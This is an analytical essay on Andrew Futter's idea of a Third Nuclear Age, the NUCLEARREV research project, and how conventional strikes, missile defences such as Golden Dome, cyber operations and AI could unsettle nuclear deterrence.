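# Andrew Futter's Third Nuclear Age: the concept and the European research project behind it

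## Nuclear ages and the Leicester project

The Third Nuclear Age is a name for the present period in the history of nuclear weapons. Andrew Futter, Professor of International Politics at the University of Leicester, argues that the world is moving into this period because weapons without nuclear warheads can now threaten nuclear forces, several great powers compete where two once did, and states no longer agree on the rules. In his account, the first age was the Cold War, when people mainly feared a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second was the decades that followed, when Western governments worried more about new nuclear states and terrorists.

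Futter received his doctorate from the University of Birmingham in 2011, joined Leicester the next year and became a professor in 2020, according to his project's website, The Third Nuclear Age. His University of Leicester staff profile, *Professor Andrew Futter*, lists a book on American missile defence, another on cyber threats to nuclear weapons (*Hacking the Bomb*) and a textbook on nuclear politics. So he had already studied two of the technologies in question separately before he argued that their combined effect amounts to a new era.

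### The vocabulary of deterrence

Most of the argument relies on a few ideas from the Cold War. A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy has attacked it. Britain, for instance, always keeps a missile submarine hidden at sea so that it could retaliate even if an attacker destroyed every base in the country.

When two rivals both have this capability, they are in a state of *mutual vulnerability*, meaning each can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position for much of the Cold War. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they agreed to severe limits on missile defences, which kept both exposed. Karl-Heinz Kamp, then president of Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy, summarised the logic as "whoever shoots first dies second" in *Welcome to the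 Third Nuclear Age*, published in The National Interest.

*Counterforce* means attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces and the systems that support them. It includes strikes on missile silos but not on cities. States tend to fear counterforce weapons even when nobody plans to use them, because a successful attack would take away the victim's second strike.

There are also two ways to deter. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens unacceptable retaliation, such as destroying an attacker's capital if it destroys yours. *Deterrence by denial* makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A state with ten missiles has little reason to fire them at a country that can shoot down all ten. But the same interceptors would also blunt a rival's retaliation. If a country could destroy most of an enemy's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest, both sides would know that it had escaped mutual vulnerability.

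### The first two ages

Dividing nuclear history into ages became common in the 1990s, mostly among strategists in the United States. Keith Payne, Colin Gray and Paul Bracken published books on the subject between 1996 and 1999. Futter and Zala (2021) give the standard version in *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age*. (Benjamin Zala, Futter's most frequent co-author, was then at the Australian National University.) In the First Nuclear Age, from 1945 to the end of the Cold War, the main danger was an East–West war that could end in a full nuclear exchange, and the superpowers managed it through mutual vulnerability and arms control. In the Second, attention moved to regional nuclear powers, "rogue" states and terrorist groups, although the United States and Russia still had far more warheads than anyone else.

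Gray wanted to stop small hostile states with missiles from limiting what the United States could do abroad, so he advocated missile defence.

Bracken offered a fuller theory in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Structure of the Second Nuclear Age* (2003). He complained that people used the term loosely, and he defined the age by the spread of the bomb for reasons unconnected with the Soviet–American rivalry. He listed six structural differences from the Cold War, of which the most interesting is the number of players. In a duel between two nuclear states that can both retaliate, waiting is the safe choice. In what the game theorist Martin Shubik called a "truel", where each of three players opposes the other two, waiting can be sinister, because the third player may be letting the others destroy each other before finishing off whatever survives. The other five differences concern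 the new nuclear states. They treat the bomb as part of building a nation, they develop it in secret because a non-proliferation regime already exists, they are nearly all Asian, they are poor enough for a nuclear programme to leave their conventional forces short of money, and they can copy what others worked out at great expense.

### Who first spoke of a third

Futter and Zala did not invent the phrase. Kamp used it in May 2016 and dated the new age from Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. His worry was NATO's lack of a nuclear strategy for dealing with a hostile and, in his view, declining Russia. A year later Rühle and Rühle (2017), in *Contours of a Third Nuclear Age*, replied that "we still live in the second nuclear age" and that earlier announcements of a third or fourth had "failed to convince". The two, a former German defence planner and a NATO official, named six developments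 that would change their minds:

- the actual use of a nuclear weapon
- a major accident or cyberattack in a nuclear power's military infrastructure
- nuclear terrorism
- a cascade of new nuclear states
- the decline of American protection for allies
- a legal upheaval such as a treaty banning nuclear weapons

Conventional weapons that can destroy nuclear forces are not on the list.

Two journal articles then used the phrase in their titles, one by Michal Smetana in 2018 on American nuclear policy and one by Jenny Naylor in 2019. Futter and Zala, who cite both in their first footnote, gave the phrase a definite meaning. They were developing their own idea at about the same time. They had been writing together about advanced American conventional weapons and disarmament since 2013, and in a chapter of *Emerging Non-Nuclear Technology and the Future of the Global Nuclear Order*, Futter and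 Zala (2019) described the world as on the cusp of a new era with three possible pathways, only one of which might lead away from nuclear weapons. Zala gave a seminar at Harvard with much the same content. The announcement, the Belfer Center's *Strategic Stability and the Onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, already contains the main claim of the 2021 article, that non-nuclear weapons will come to shape nuclear forces and arms control as much as nuclear weapons do.

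Others have since taken it up, among them David Cooper, in a 2021 book on arms control. The most prominent was Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, who as Chief of the Defence Staff was the head of Britain's armed forces. On 4 December 2024 he told the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, that "a third nuclear age is upon us". Radakin (2024), in *Chief of the Defence Staff RUSI Lecture 2024*, described all three ages. He said the first had two blocs and deterrence, the second had disarmament efforts and counter-proliferation, and the third has "multiple and concurrent dilemmas", spreading nuclear and disruptive technologies, and almost none of the old security arrangements. His examples were Russian threats to use tactical nuclear weapons, China's build-up, Iran's failure to cooperate with inspectors and North Korea's missiles.

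Radakin's description is close to Futter's, which also has many rivals, new technology and fading rules. But Radakin did not mention Futter or the danger that worries Futter and Zala most, a disarming attack with non-nuclear weapons. He saw the new age as a reason to renew Britain's submarines and warheads, whereas Futter and Zala think the least dangerous course is mutual restraint in the new non-nuclear weapons.

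Other uses of the term are further from Futter's. The National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025) dates the start of a "third nuclear era" to the late 2010s, with the arrival of great-power competition. A strategy brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, dates the end of the second age to 2021. Gideon Rose, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses "third age" to mean a coming series of crises over new nuclear states, which sounds much like the second age. Giordano and Williams (2023), in *Miniaturization as a Grail in the Third Nuclear Age*, emphasize the appeal of small, "tactical-size" weapons. In July 2026, Braut-Hegghammer and Bowers (2026), in *Small States and the Third Nuclear Age*, applied the phrase to small countries under an ally's nuclear protection and defined it only as a time of "profound and rapid political, strategic and technological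 change".

So the spread of the phrase is weak evidence for Futter's version of the idea, and it has not spread very far. A network of students and young professionals interviewed 30 officials and experts for International Student/Young Pugwash's *The Third Nuclear Age*, and only five used the term or had heard of it. Most of the 30 still agreed that the present is less secure and carries a greater risk of escalation.

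### Are the ages real?

An obvious objection to all this is that one can divide history anywhere. Levite wrote of a fourth nuclear age in *Heading for the Fourth Nuclear Age* (2009), before most people had heard of a third. In *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, Miller, Legvold and Freedman divide the period into unmanaged competition from 1945 to 1970, managed rivalry to 2000 and erosion after that, which puts one of the breaks in the middle of the Cold War. Bracken thought the Second Nuclear Age might have begun with India's test in 1974, while the Russian analyst Veselov, in *At the Turn of the Nuclear Ages*, dates it to 1998, when India and Pakistan both tested.

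People can number the nuclear ages differently even when they look at the same facts. In November 2025 the strategist Matthew Kroenig said "we're entering the third nuclear age", referring to the arms race between the United States, Russia and China. The Atlantic Council reprinted the remark in *Kroenig quoted in Wall Street Journal on the new nuclear age* (2025). A month later Defense.info's *The Second Nuclear Age Arrives* (2025) presented the same race as the second nuclear age that Bracken had predicted.

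The other criticism is that the scheme reflects Washington's view of the world. Bracken's essay, for example, attributes "an icy rationality" to the superpowers and "an emotional nationalism" to the new nuclear states, which is an odd contrast given the Cuban Missile Crisis. Futter (2022) concedes most of this in *Deterrence, Disruptive Technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age*, acknowledging that start dates always feel arbitrary, that the division makes more sense from a Western viewpoint, and that it largely leaves out the experience of countries beyond Europe and North America. However, Veselov's article shows that at least one Russian analyst finds the scheme useful.

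Futter and Zala argue that "nuclear ages begin in the mind." In their account, analysts first persuade one another that the main danger has changed. If enough people come to agree, the view becomes conventional wisdom, and governments act on it by paying for new weapons, leaving old treaties and naming new enemies. At that point, they argue, a distinct nuclear age exists because people have believed in it and acted on that belief.

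Their test case is the Second Nuclear Age. In the 1990s American strategists came to believe they could not rely on the threat of punishment to deter rogue states, and pressed for denial instead. By 1997 the Pentagon was calling missile defence "an essential hedge against the failure of deterrence". In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and that year's Nuclear Posture Review put nuclear and conventional, offensive and defensive forces into one "new triad". Officials said all this was aimed at rogue states. Russia and China had never fully accepted the American view of a new age, but they saw that the same weapons might in principle threaten any arsenal, and began to build their own.

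This is a good answer to at least part of the charge of Western bias. If an American idea changes what Russia and China build, it matters even to people who reject it, and historians have to take it into account. The answer is weaker for the billions of people in states without nuclear weapons. Futter and Zala admit that the division between the few states that have the bomb and the many that have given it up stayed the same from the first age to the second, so a diplomat from a state without the bomb could reasonably say that there has been only one nuclear age.

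Futter and Zala's answer on arbitrariness is weaker, because they do not say how many people must hold a belief, or which people, before an age has begun. Opinion in Washington seems to have been enough for the second. Their causal argument is shaky too. By their own account, missile defence research goes back to the 1940s, and many American officials had never liked mutual vulnerability. Talk of a Second Nuclear Age may have changed policy, or it may have given people who already wanted missile defences a better argument for them. The strategists and Pentagon documents that Futter and Zala quote fit either reading.

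Futter's own claim in 2022 is more modest and easier to defend. He treats an age as a way of seeing which nuclear dangers rank highest at a given time, and does not insist that it is historically accurate. This raises the question of who ranks the dangers, which his research project encountered fairly early.

### The NUCLEARREV project

The European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of academic research, funded the project through Consolidator Grant 866155. *Towards a Third Nuclear Age*, on the project's site, The Third Nuclear Age, gives the sum as €1,642,826 and the dates as August 2020 to July 2025. The project, officially shortened to NUCLEARREV, studied how "strategic conventional weapons", its original term for strategic non-nuclear weapons, would change the global nuclear order. One stated objective was to "make the case for a revolution in nuclear affairs", so the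 team began with its conclusion already in view, though grant proposals are often worded this way.

The plan combined interviews, archival research, workshops to gather reactions in different regions, and a war game in which players make governments' decisions in an imagined crisis. It covered the Euro-Atlantic area, South Asia, Northeast Asia and the Middle East. *Towards a Third Nuclear Age*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's public database of research results, describes four work packages. In the first 18 months, Futter hired the team and mapped the technologies. The next 18 months focused on the regions. The third package was to challenge "global nuclear orthodoxy", and the fourth was to define the Third Nuclear Age, with a monograph by Futter as the final product.

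Besides Futter and Zala, the core team consisted of Ludovica Castelli, Cameron Hunter, Olamide Samuel and Francesca Silvestri, who all co-wrote the project's 2025 book. Their interests varied. CORDIS lists publications by Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen on a Chinese orbital weapon, by Castelli on Italy and the treaty banning nuclear weapons, by Silvestri and Futter on South Asia, and by Samuel and Futter on poorer countries' access to nuclear technology.

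CORDIS records that during the first work package the team decided to study geopolitics and norms alongside technology, and later added nuclear power and the states of the Global South. The Third Nuclear Age, on the project's site, explains that the new weapons do require a rethink of the nuclear order, but that technological change happens within wider political and normative structures. This is sensible enough, since what an interceptor means between two states depends on whether they have agreed to limit such weapons. The regional research also supported the broader approach, because the team found that nuclear politics looks very different from different parts of the world. Futter had been leaning in this direction from the start. The title of a paper he published in January 2021, five months into the grant, put disruptive technologies next to "the withering of restraint" and "the return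 of great power politics".

The wider scope makes the concept harder to test. The original question was about the effects of a class of weapons, and evidence could in principle settle it. Once the Third Nuclear Age also includes great-power rivalry and disputes over norms, nearly any bad news about nuclear weapons seems to confirm it.

It is also hard to check what became of the plan. As of June 2026, CORDIS had no final report. Its latest summary is dated August 2023 to January 2025, but the text is still the mid-term report, which stops in March 2023. Neither the summary nor the publication list includes results from the war game, though the newest item on the list dates from January 2023, so later results could be missing. It is unclear from CORDIS whether the team ever played the game. This is unfortunate because the game was the method in the plan best suited to showing whether leaders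 who fear for their nuclear forces become quicker to use them.

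## How non-nuclear weapons could unsettle nuclear deterrence

In their 2021 article, Futter and Zala treat a disarming attack with non-nuclear weapons as a worst case, and doubt that governments will attempt it often, if ever. But they think fear of such an attack will shape what nuclear states build, how they deploy their forces and what they will agree to limit. Some steps in their argument are much stronger than others.

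### From rogue states to great powers

As early as 1993, the American strategist Brad Roberts recommended missile defences against rogue states, together with long-range strike, stealth and the ability to hunt submarines in shallow water. Advocates said that such weapons would not affect deterrence between the United States and Russia. Futter and Zala reply that hardly anyone worked out how this two-tier arrangement would work in practice. Officials in Beijing have only Washington's assurance that an accurate missile is meant for North Korea. Keeping the number of these weapons small would reassure them more than promises, but the number has grown.

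These weapons include missile defences, which the United States, Russia, China and India have deployed or are deploying. Conventional cruise and hypersonic missiles may be able to hit silos, and perhaps mobile launchers. New sensors may make submarines easier to track. Anti-satellite weapons can destroy the satellites that give warning of an attack. Futter and Zala also include cyber operations and artificial intelligence.

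They worry about the combination, in which sensors would find the enemy's nuclear forces, precise weapons would destroy most of them, and missile defences would intercept the rest. *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (Kroenig 2021) describes much the same sequence. So nobody can judge a missile defence without knowing what its owner can destroy on the ground. The United States and Russia acknowledged this link in the preamble to New START, their 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear arms. In 2019 the Pentagon announced that it would accept no limits on missile defence.

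### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows how strike and defence work together. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and its opponent has 100 interceptors, each with an independent 50% chance of stopping a warhead. If the opponent has not struck first, its interceptors can engage only half the warheads. They stop about 50, and about 150 get through.

Now suppose a non-nuclear strike destroys 90% of the warheads before launch. Only 20 remain, so the opponent can fire five interceptors at each. A warhead gets past all five with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so on average 20/32, or about 0.6, warheads arrive.

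| Share destroyed before launch | Warheads left | Interceptors per warhead | Expected arrivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 0.5 | 150 |
| 50% | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 75% | 50 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 5 | 0.6 |

The defence matters only if the strike destroys most of the arsenal. If the strike destroys half, about 50 warheads still get past the defence, which is more than enough to ruin any country. Without interceptors, even a strike that destroys 90% of the arsenal leaves 20 warheads on their way.

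Even in the bottom row, where an average of 0.6 warheads get through, there is a 47% chance that at least one does. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that interceptors fail independently. If a decoy that fools one interceptor fools them all, all 20 warheads might arrive. An attacker would therefore need great confidence in both the strike and the defence, but the other country only has to suspect that its opponent might one day have that confidence to become afraid.

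### Temptation and misreading

During the Cold War, disarming a nuclear opponent would almost certainly have required nuclear weapons. Using them would have broken what the political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against their use. Because a conventional strike would not break this taboo, Futter and Zala infer that leaders would be more tempted to launch one and that their opponents would find such an attack easier to imagine.

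They do not expect a disarming strike to come out of the blue, because any of the weapons might work less well than planned. The danger would come in a conventional war that already seemed likely to escalate, when one side might see such a strike as the least bad option. The other side, expecting this, might use its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

The nuclear taboo supports only part of this argument. A leader might feel freer to order a conventional attack because it avoids a moral obstacle, but the victim could still retaliate with any nuclear weapons that survive. The leader would also have less reason to think the attack would work, because conventional warheads are worse than nuclear ones at destroying hardened silos.

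Futter and Zala's point about misreading is more persuasive because it doesn't require anyone to plan a disarming strike. They build on Barry Posen, who argued in 1991 that forces designed to attack an enemy's nuclear weapons make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear by accident. Several states keep nuclear and conventional missiles together, or control both through the same command systems. Suppose the United States bombs a Chinese missile base to protect its ships during a war over Taiwan. If the base also holds nuclear missiles, Chinese leaders have to decide within minutes whether they are seeing a limited attack or the start of a disarming one. The Americans may know the attack is limited, but they have no quick way to prove it.

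### Four possible futures

Futter and Zala describe four ways this could develop. They think the likeliest is *proliferation and arms racing*, in which existing nuclear states enlarge and improve their arsenals to be sure their weapons would get through. Retaliation would remain possible, but it would require far more weapons and constant spending, as it did in the 1950s and 1960s. They suspect that fewer new states would seek the bomb, because a small new arsenal would be easy to destroy. The opposite could also happen, since a government that fears precision weapons has a stronger motive to get the bomb.

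Futter and Zala consider *one state's advantage* highly destabilising. In this scenario, a country, most probably the United States, gets far enough ahead to threaten its rivals' ability to retaliate. Its leaders may assume that everyone knows they mean no harm, and take more risks. Futter and Zala quote James Forrestal, an American defence secretary when only the United States had the bomb, who said that "we can assume certain risks otherwise unacceptable". Rivals would keep their forces on high alert and rush countermeasures into service before testing them properly.

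Under *restraint*, governments limit the new weapons by treaty or custom. Futter and Zala judge this the least dangerous course, although it would leave nuclear weapons at the centre of world politics. The least likely future is *stability through non-nuclear weapons*, in which conventional strike and defence systems spread until no state can rely on a nuclear arsenal, and states deter one another without one. This might lead to nuclear disarmament, though perhaps with more conventional wars.

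For restraint they offer a list of possibilities more than a plan:

- limits on weapons that states have not yet widely deployed
- bargains across categories, which might for example trade interceptors for hypersonic missiles
- norms against using the new weapons, and more openness about what they are for
- lower alert levels, better early warning and a hotline linking all nuclear-armed states
- joint war games to find the likeliest routes to nuclear use

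The most radical idea is a unilateral American freeze on these weapons. Futter and Zala consider it the logical solution because the United States leads in them. They admit that Washington would never stop just to let others catch up, but it might stop to avoid an expensive race. A freeze would also require American leaders to accept once more that their country is vulnerable, which few politicians would want to explain to voters.

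Restraint has become harder since Futter and Zala wrote. New START's limits ended on 5 February 2026, and in *Signal and Substance* Grey Dynamics expects Russia to put more warheads on its existing missiles. Futter and Zala had allowed that restraint might come only after a period of arms racing, as it did in the Cold War.

### Feasibility and fear

Futter and Zala concede that a disarming strike with non-nuclear weapons alone "is not yet technically feasible", and may never become so during the Third Nuclear Age. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every silo, truck and submarine at about the same time. As the table shows, the plan fails if the strike falls even modestly short.

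Other scholars doubt that new technology matters so much. Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge edited a 2019 special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on the subject. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, quotes their view that "very few technologies fundamentally reshape the dynamics of international conflict", and takes the collection's main finding to be that predictions of arms races and sudden wars are unjustified. Talmadge's own essay looked at Cold War weapons that could threaten nuclear forces and their command systems. She found that political and military choices usually created the reasons to escalate, while the weapons rarely did so by themselves but sometimes sped up escalation.

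In one of the special issue's less reassuring essays, Jacquelyn Schneider argued that when armed forces depend on centralised networks that an enemy can attack, both sides have an incentive to strike first. Grauer also complained that most of the essays treated each technology in isolation, although states are likely to use several together. Futter and Zala's article fills this gap, but the fact that others overlooked the combination does not show that it is dangerous.

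Their main reply to the feasibility objection is that governments plan for what an enemy may be able to do later. They cite Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, who recalled having to balance Soviet forces "that we believed might exist tomorrow". The Russian case gives this argument some support. Kristensen (2026) describes Russian leaders' "long-held conviction" that American missile defence is a real future threat to their ability to retaliate, although the existing system could not stop a large Russian attack. Russia has also developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo that could go around American defences.

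This reply makes the argument very hard to refute, because weapons that work threaten nuclear forces and fear of weapons that don't work has the same effect. Fear can also lead to quite different policies. A government that moves its missiles onto submarines and trucks makes a disarming strike harder and gives itself more time to think, while one that plans to launch at the first warning leaves itself less time. Futter and Zala have good evidence that fear of non-nuclear weapons influences what states build, but much less that it makes nuclear war more likely.

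### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's strategic nuclear forces with very cheap conventional weapons. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia, hid them in cargo trucks near air bases and launched them by remote control. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, by the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann, reports that Jane's analysts confirmed at least 22 were destroyed or heavily damaged. These included Tu-95 bombers, but Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's other type of strategic bomber.

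The Ukrainian drone attack showed that a state can destroy nuclear delivery systems without nuclear weapons, as Futter and Zala argue, and that it need not be a great power to do so. Their article deals mainly with costly US, Russian, Chinese and Indian programmes, whereas each Ukrainian drone cost about $500, according to an analyst quoted in Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*.

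Russian doctrine had long held that a conventional attack on strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Ukraine attacked those forces anyway, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. An Atlantic Council commentary concludes that strategists exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks.

This is a fair warning against treating escalation as automatic, but it goes too far as a general rule, because the attack came nowhere near disarming Russia. Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites an estimate of 330 land-based intercontinental missiles, 192 submarine-launched missiles and 58 strategic bombers. If Ukraine had destroyed all the bombers, which make up about a tenth of the total, 522 missiles would have remained. Bombers also sit in the open at known airfields, and Missile Matters doubts that Russia expects them to survive the start of a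 nuclear war. The Polish research institute PISM likewise concluded that Russia could still retaliate after a first strike.

Russian leaders could also see why Ukraine wanted to hit these aircraft, since the same bombers and crews had been firing conventional cruise missiles at it. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and could not stop a large Russian nuclear attack. The raid would therefore have been hard to mistake for the start of a disarming strike. A similar attack by the United States, which has a large nuclear arsenal and missile defences, would be much easier to misread. Hoffmann suggests that Moscow would take the destruction of a missile submarine in port more seriously.

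An earlier Ukrainian operation comes closer to the kind of attack that worries Futter and Zala. In May 2024 Ukraine sent drones against Russian early-warning radars, which watch for incoming missiles. Damage to these radars could make a government fear that it would not see an attack coming. No nuclear response followed then either, but Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, said in Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that the United States had probably hinted to Ukraine to be careful with certain targets. If he is right, privately urged restraint may be part of the reason the war has stayed below the nuclear threshold, and the record is weaker evidence of how much provocation Russia would tolerate without it.

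The bomber raid did change perceptions elsewhere. General David Allvin, then chief of the US Air Force, said Americans might ask themselves, "Wow, what would we do" if someone attacked them the same way. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* warned that other large militaries may be just as exposed. These reactions fit the claim that a demonstration can influence planning even if it barely changes the balance of nuclear forces.

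### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence for the whole United States, which his administration soon renamed Golden Dome. Wohrer and Fayet (2026), in *Les fausses promesses du Golden Dome*, describe it as a major departure from the previous administration's policy. In its 2022 Missile Defense Review, the Pentagon said that American defences could not handle a Russian or Chinese attack and were never meant to. Golden Dome is supposed to stop missiles from anyone, so Washington has openly stopped distinguishing between rogue states and major powers in its missile defence policy.

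Trump said the success rate would be very close to 100%. In May 2026 the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that such a system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon had not released a detailed design, so the CBO priced one of its own, based on Trump's order. The Pentagon's figure was $185 billion, though this seems to cover a shorter period and perhaps a smaller system.

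Most of Golden Dome's projected $1.2 trillion cost would go on 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which together could engage only ten missiles at once. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the CBO's explanation of why so many are needed. An interceptor has three to five minutes to reach a missile before the missile's engines stop burning, so it must already be nearby in low orbit. Satellites in low orbit keep circling the Earth, and at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site. The United States would need thousands in orbit to have 20 within reach of the site, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Each satellite lasts about five years, so the country would have to build roughly 30,000 to keep the system going for 20 years.

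The CBO concluded that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm this system. As of August 2026, the constellation of interceptors did not yet exist (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Golden Dome is therefore no evidence that the United States is about to escape mutual vulnerability.

However, the system could worry Russia or China even if it couldn't stop a full-scale attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the CBO's version could fully engage a small attack from either country. Retaliation after a successful US first strike might also be small, but the strike would have to be extraordinarily effective. If the United States destroyed 90% of Russia's 522 land- and submarine-based missiles, about 52 would survive, more than five times what the space-based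 interceptors could engage at once. But Russian planners have to consider the 2040s, when the United States may have more interceptors and better conventional missiles.

The CBO's conclusions resemble Futter and Zala's. It wrote that the strategic consequences "hinge on an adversary's perception of the defense's capability" and on how the adversary responds. It added that Russia and China might enlarge their arsenals even though they could already overwhelm the system. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* finds it hard to imagine either country launching a massive nuclear first strike because of the programme, but expects they may develop weapons to defeat it. So the programme fits the arms-racing scenario far better than the fear of an imminent disarming strike.

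Even the argument about arms racing is still partly a forecast. The 2022 Missile Defense Review reported that Russia and China were building more and better missiles more than two years before Trump's order. Showing that Golden Dome caused a further build-up would require evidence that Moscow or Beijing changed its plans because of it. American officials also present the programme as a response to other countries' weapons. When an interviewer asked General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, whether the programme might be destabilising, he pointed to China's heavy investment in hypersonic and space weapons and said the United States had a responsibility to protect its citizens from them.

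## Cyber operations, artificial intelligence and the problem of "emerging technology"

Russian and Chinese analysts can count American interceptors and estimate how many missiles those interceptors would stop, but they can't assess a cyber weapon this way because its owner keeps it secret and may be able to use it only once.

Futter and Zala divide cyberattacks on nuclear systems by their purpose. Popular fears are mostly about attacks that *enable* a weapon, in which hackers cause a launch or an explosion. Futter and Zala are more interested in attacks that *disable* weapons, by stopping them from working or making their owner doubt that they would work. In *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology* (2021), Futter suggested that terrorists would be more likely to want to cause a launch, and governments to prevent one.

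Cyberattacks that disable nuclear weapons matter more to the Third Nuclear Age than those that cause a launch, because they help one state disarm another, as a missile strike on a silo does. Hackers who caused a launch could start a catastrophe, but they would not serve that purpose.

The distinction is not always clear. Futter and Zala count planting false reports of an incoming attack in an early-warning system as a way of disabling nuclear forces, but a government that believed the reports might launch its missiles.

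### Stopping missiles before launch

American officials use the phrase "left of launch" for operations that stop a missile from being fired successfully. Futter thinks these are worse for stability than interceptors. The attacker has to get into the other side's systems before any launch, so a policy that officials present as defence looks much more like pre-emption. If the victim discovers the intrusion during a crisis, it may conclude that a disarming attack has begun. The attacker might also break something by accident, which is particularly dangerous if the missiles are on high alert.

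Secrecy creates another problem, which Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay described in 2017. If one country secretly disables its rival's missiles, its leaders feel safe enough to take risks, but the rival's leaders still trust their missiles and see no reason to back down. If both sides knew the true balance, one of them would probably give way.

There is little public evidence about how well any of this works. Futter notes that the United States may have tried to sabotage North Korea's missile programme, though few details are known. Washington has since acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its operations against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review. These cases support Futter and Zala's view that states will combine cyber operations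 with other kinds of force. However, neither country had nuclear weapons, so the cases provide very little evidence about whether anyone could disable a nuclear arsenal.

Futter proposed that nuclear states stop targeting each other's nuclear command systems with cyber operations. The idea is sensible but hard to enforce. No government would let a rival search its most secret computers for signs of cheating, and a spy who only wants to read a system may look the same as one preparing to disable it.

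### Artificial intelligence since 2021

Futter and Zala wrote that AI "remains in its infancy", but they thought it could help states find and track nuclear forces, make weapons more autonomous, and give commanders a better picture of events. They also worried about the digital environment around AI, where information moves quickly and accidents and misjudgements become more likely.

That was a reasonable thing to write in February 2021, but it is badly out of date. ChatGPT came out 21 months later and reached 50 million users in less than two months, as NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025) notes. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit organisation in Washington.)

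Nuclear forces have used automation since the Cold War. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, made this point in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, citing the Soviet "Dead Hand", a partly automated system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Both superpowers also automated parts of their early warning systems. In 2021 Futter wrote that most AI in nuclear systems still followed fixed if-then rules, which the armed forces preferred because they were predictable.

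He listed several obstacles to wider use. One was computing power, which has grown enormously since, but others are harder to overcome. No country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to train a warning system on tests and simulations. Users may not understand how the system reached its answer, and an enemy may try to deceive it. Keeping a person in charge doesn't fully solve these problems, since an officer may trust the machine too readily or ignore it when it is right.

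Futter also saw possible benefits. Better warning could give leaders more time and more confidence that an alarm was false, and the tools that find hidden missiles could help inspectors check whether a state was keeping to a treaty.

For its 2025 study, NTI interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. The risks they raised included new paths to escalation and new weaknesses in nuclear forces, especially through AI-assisted attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security. Futter and Zala, by contrast, had concentrated on finding and disabling the weapons themselves. The experts also mentioned proliferation and terrorism, the main worries of the Second Nuclear Age. NTI did not ask them to reach a consensus, so the study is more useful for identifying risks to investigate than for judging how likely those risks are.

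### Human control over nuclear use

Governments have responded to the most obvious fear, that a machine might start a nuclear war by itself. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans need to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

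The 2022 promise is broader than the American–Chinese statement because it covers at least some of the analysis that leaders rely on, while the statement covers only the decision. A president could personally order a launch because of a mistaken AI warning without violating what Biden and Xi agreed. Neither commitment is a treaty with inspections, and neither binds Russia.

Futter had thought some agreement might be possible, because nearly all nuclear states seemed determined to keep people in charge. He saw Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo designed to operate with some autonomy, as the exception. He wanted a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons but accepted that it would probably need a very narrow definition.

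Even a fully effective ban on AI making nuclear decisions would not affect most of Futter's argument. The United States could leave every nuclear decision to humans and still use AI to look for Chinese missile launchers. China's leaders would then have to decide whether to use their missiles before they lost them.

### "Emerging", "new" and "disruptive"

In March 2021 Britain said it might reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them if "emerging technologies" posed a threat comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons. Journalists asked whether this included cyberattacks. Tom Plant of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) said in RUSI's *Britain changes policy so it can use nuclear weapons* that he thought it did not include cyberattacks in isolation, and that cyber was "definitely not 'emerging,' it's pretty substantially emerged". The wording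 mattered because Britain had attached a nuclear threat to a term that even officials did not all understand in the same way.

Futter became more careful with the term "emerging technology". In a 2020 chapter for Chatham House, another London think tank, he wrote of "so-called emerging technologies". In March 2021 he combined the labels into "emerging and disruptive" technology, which covered both novel weapons and older ones that had become more important. By October 2021 he had put "emerging" in quotation marks in the title of a lecture.

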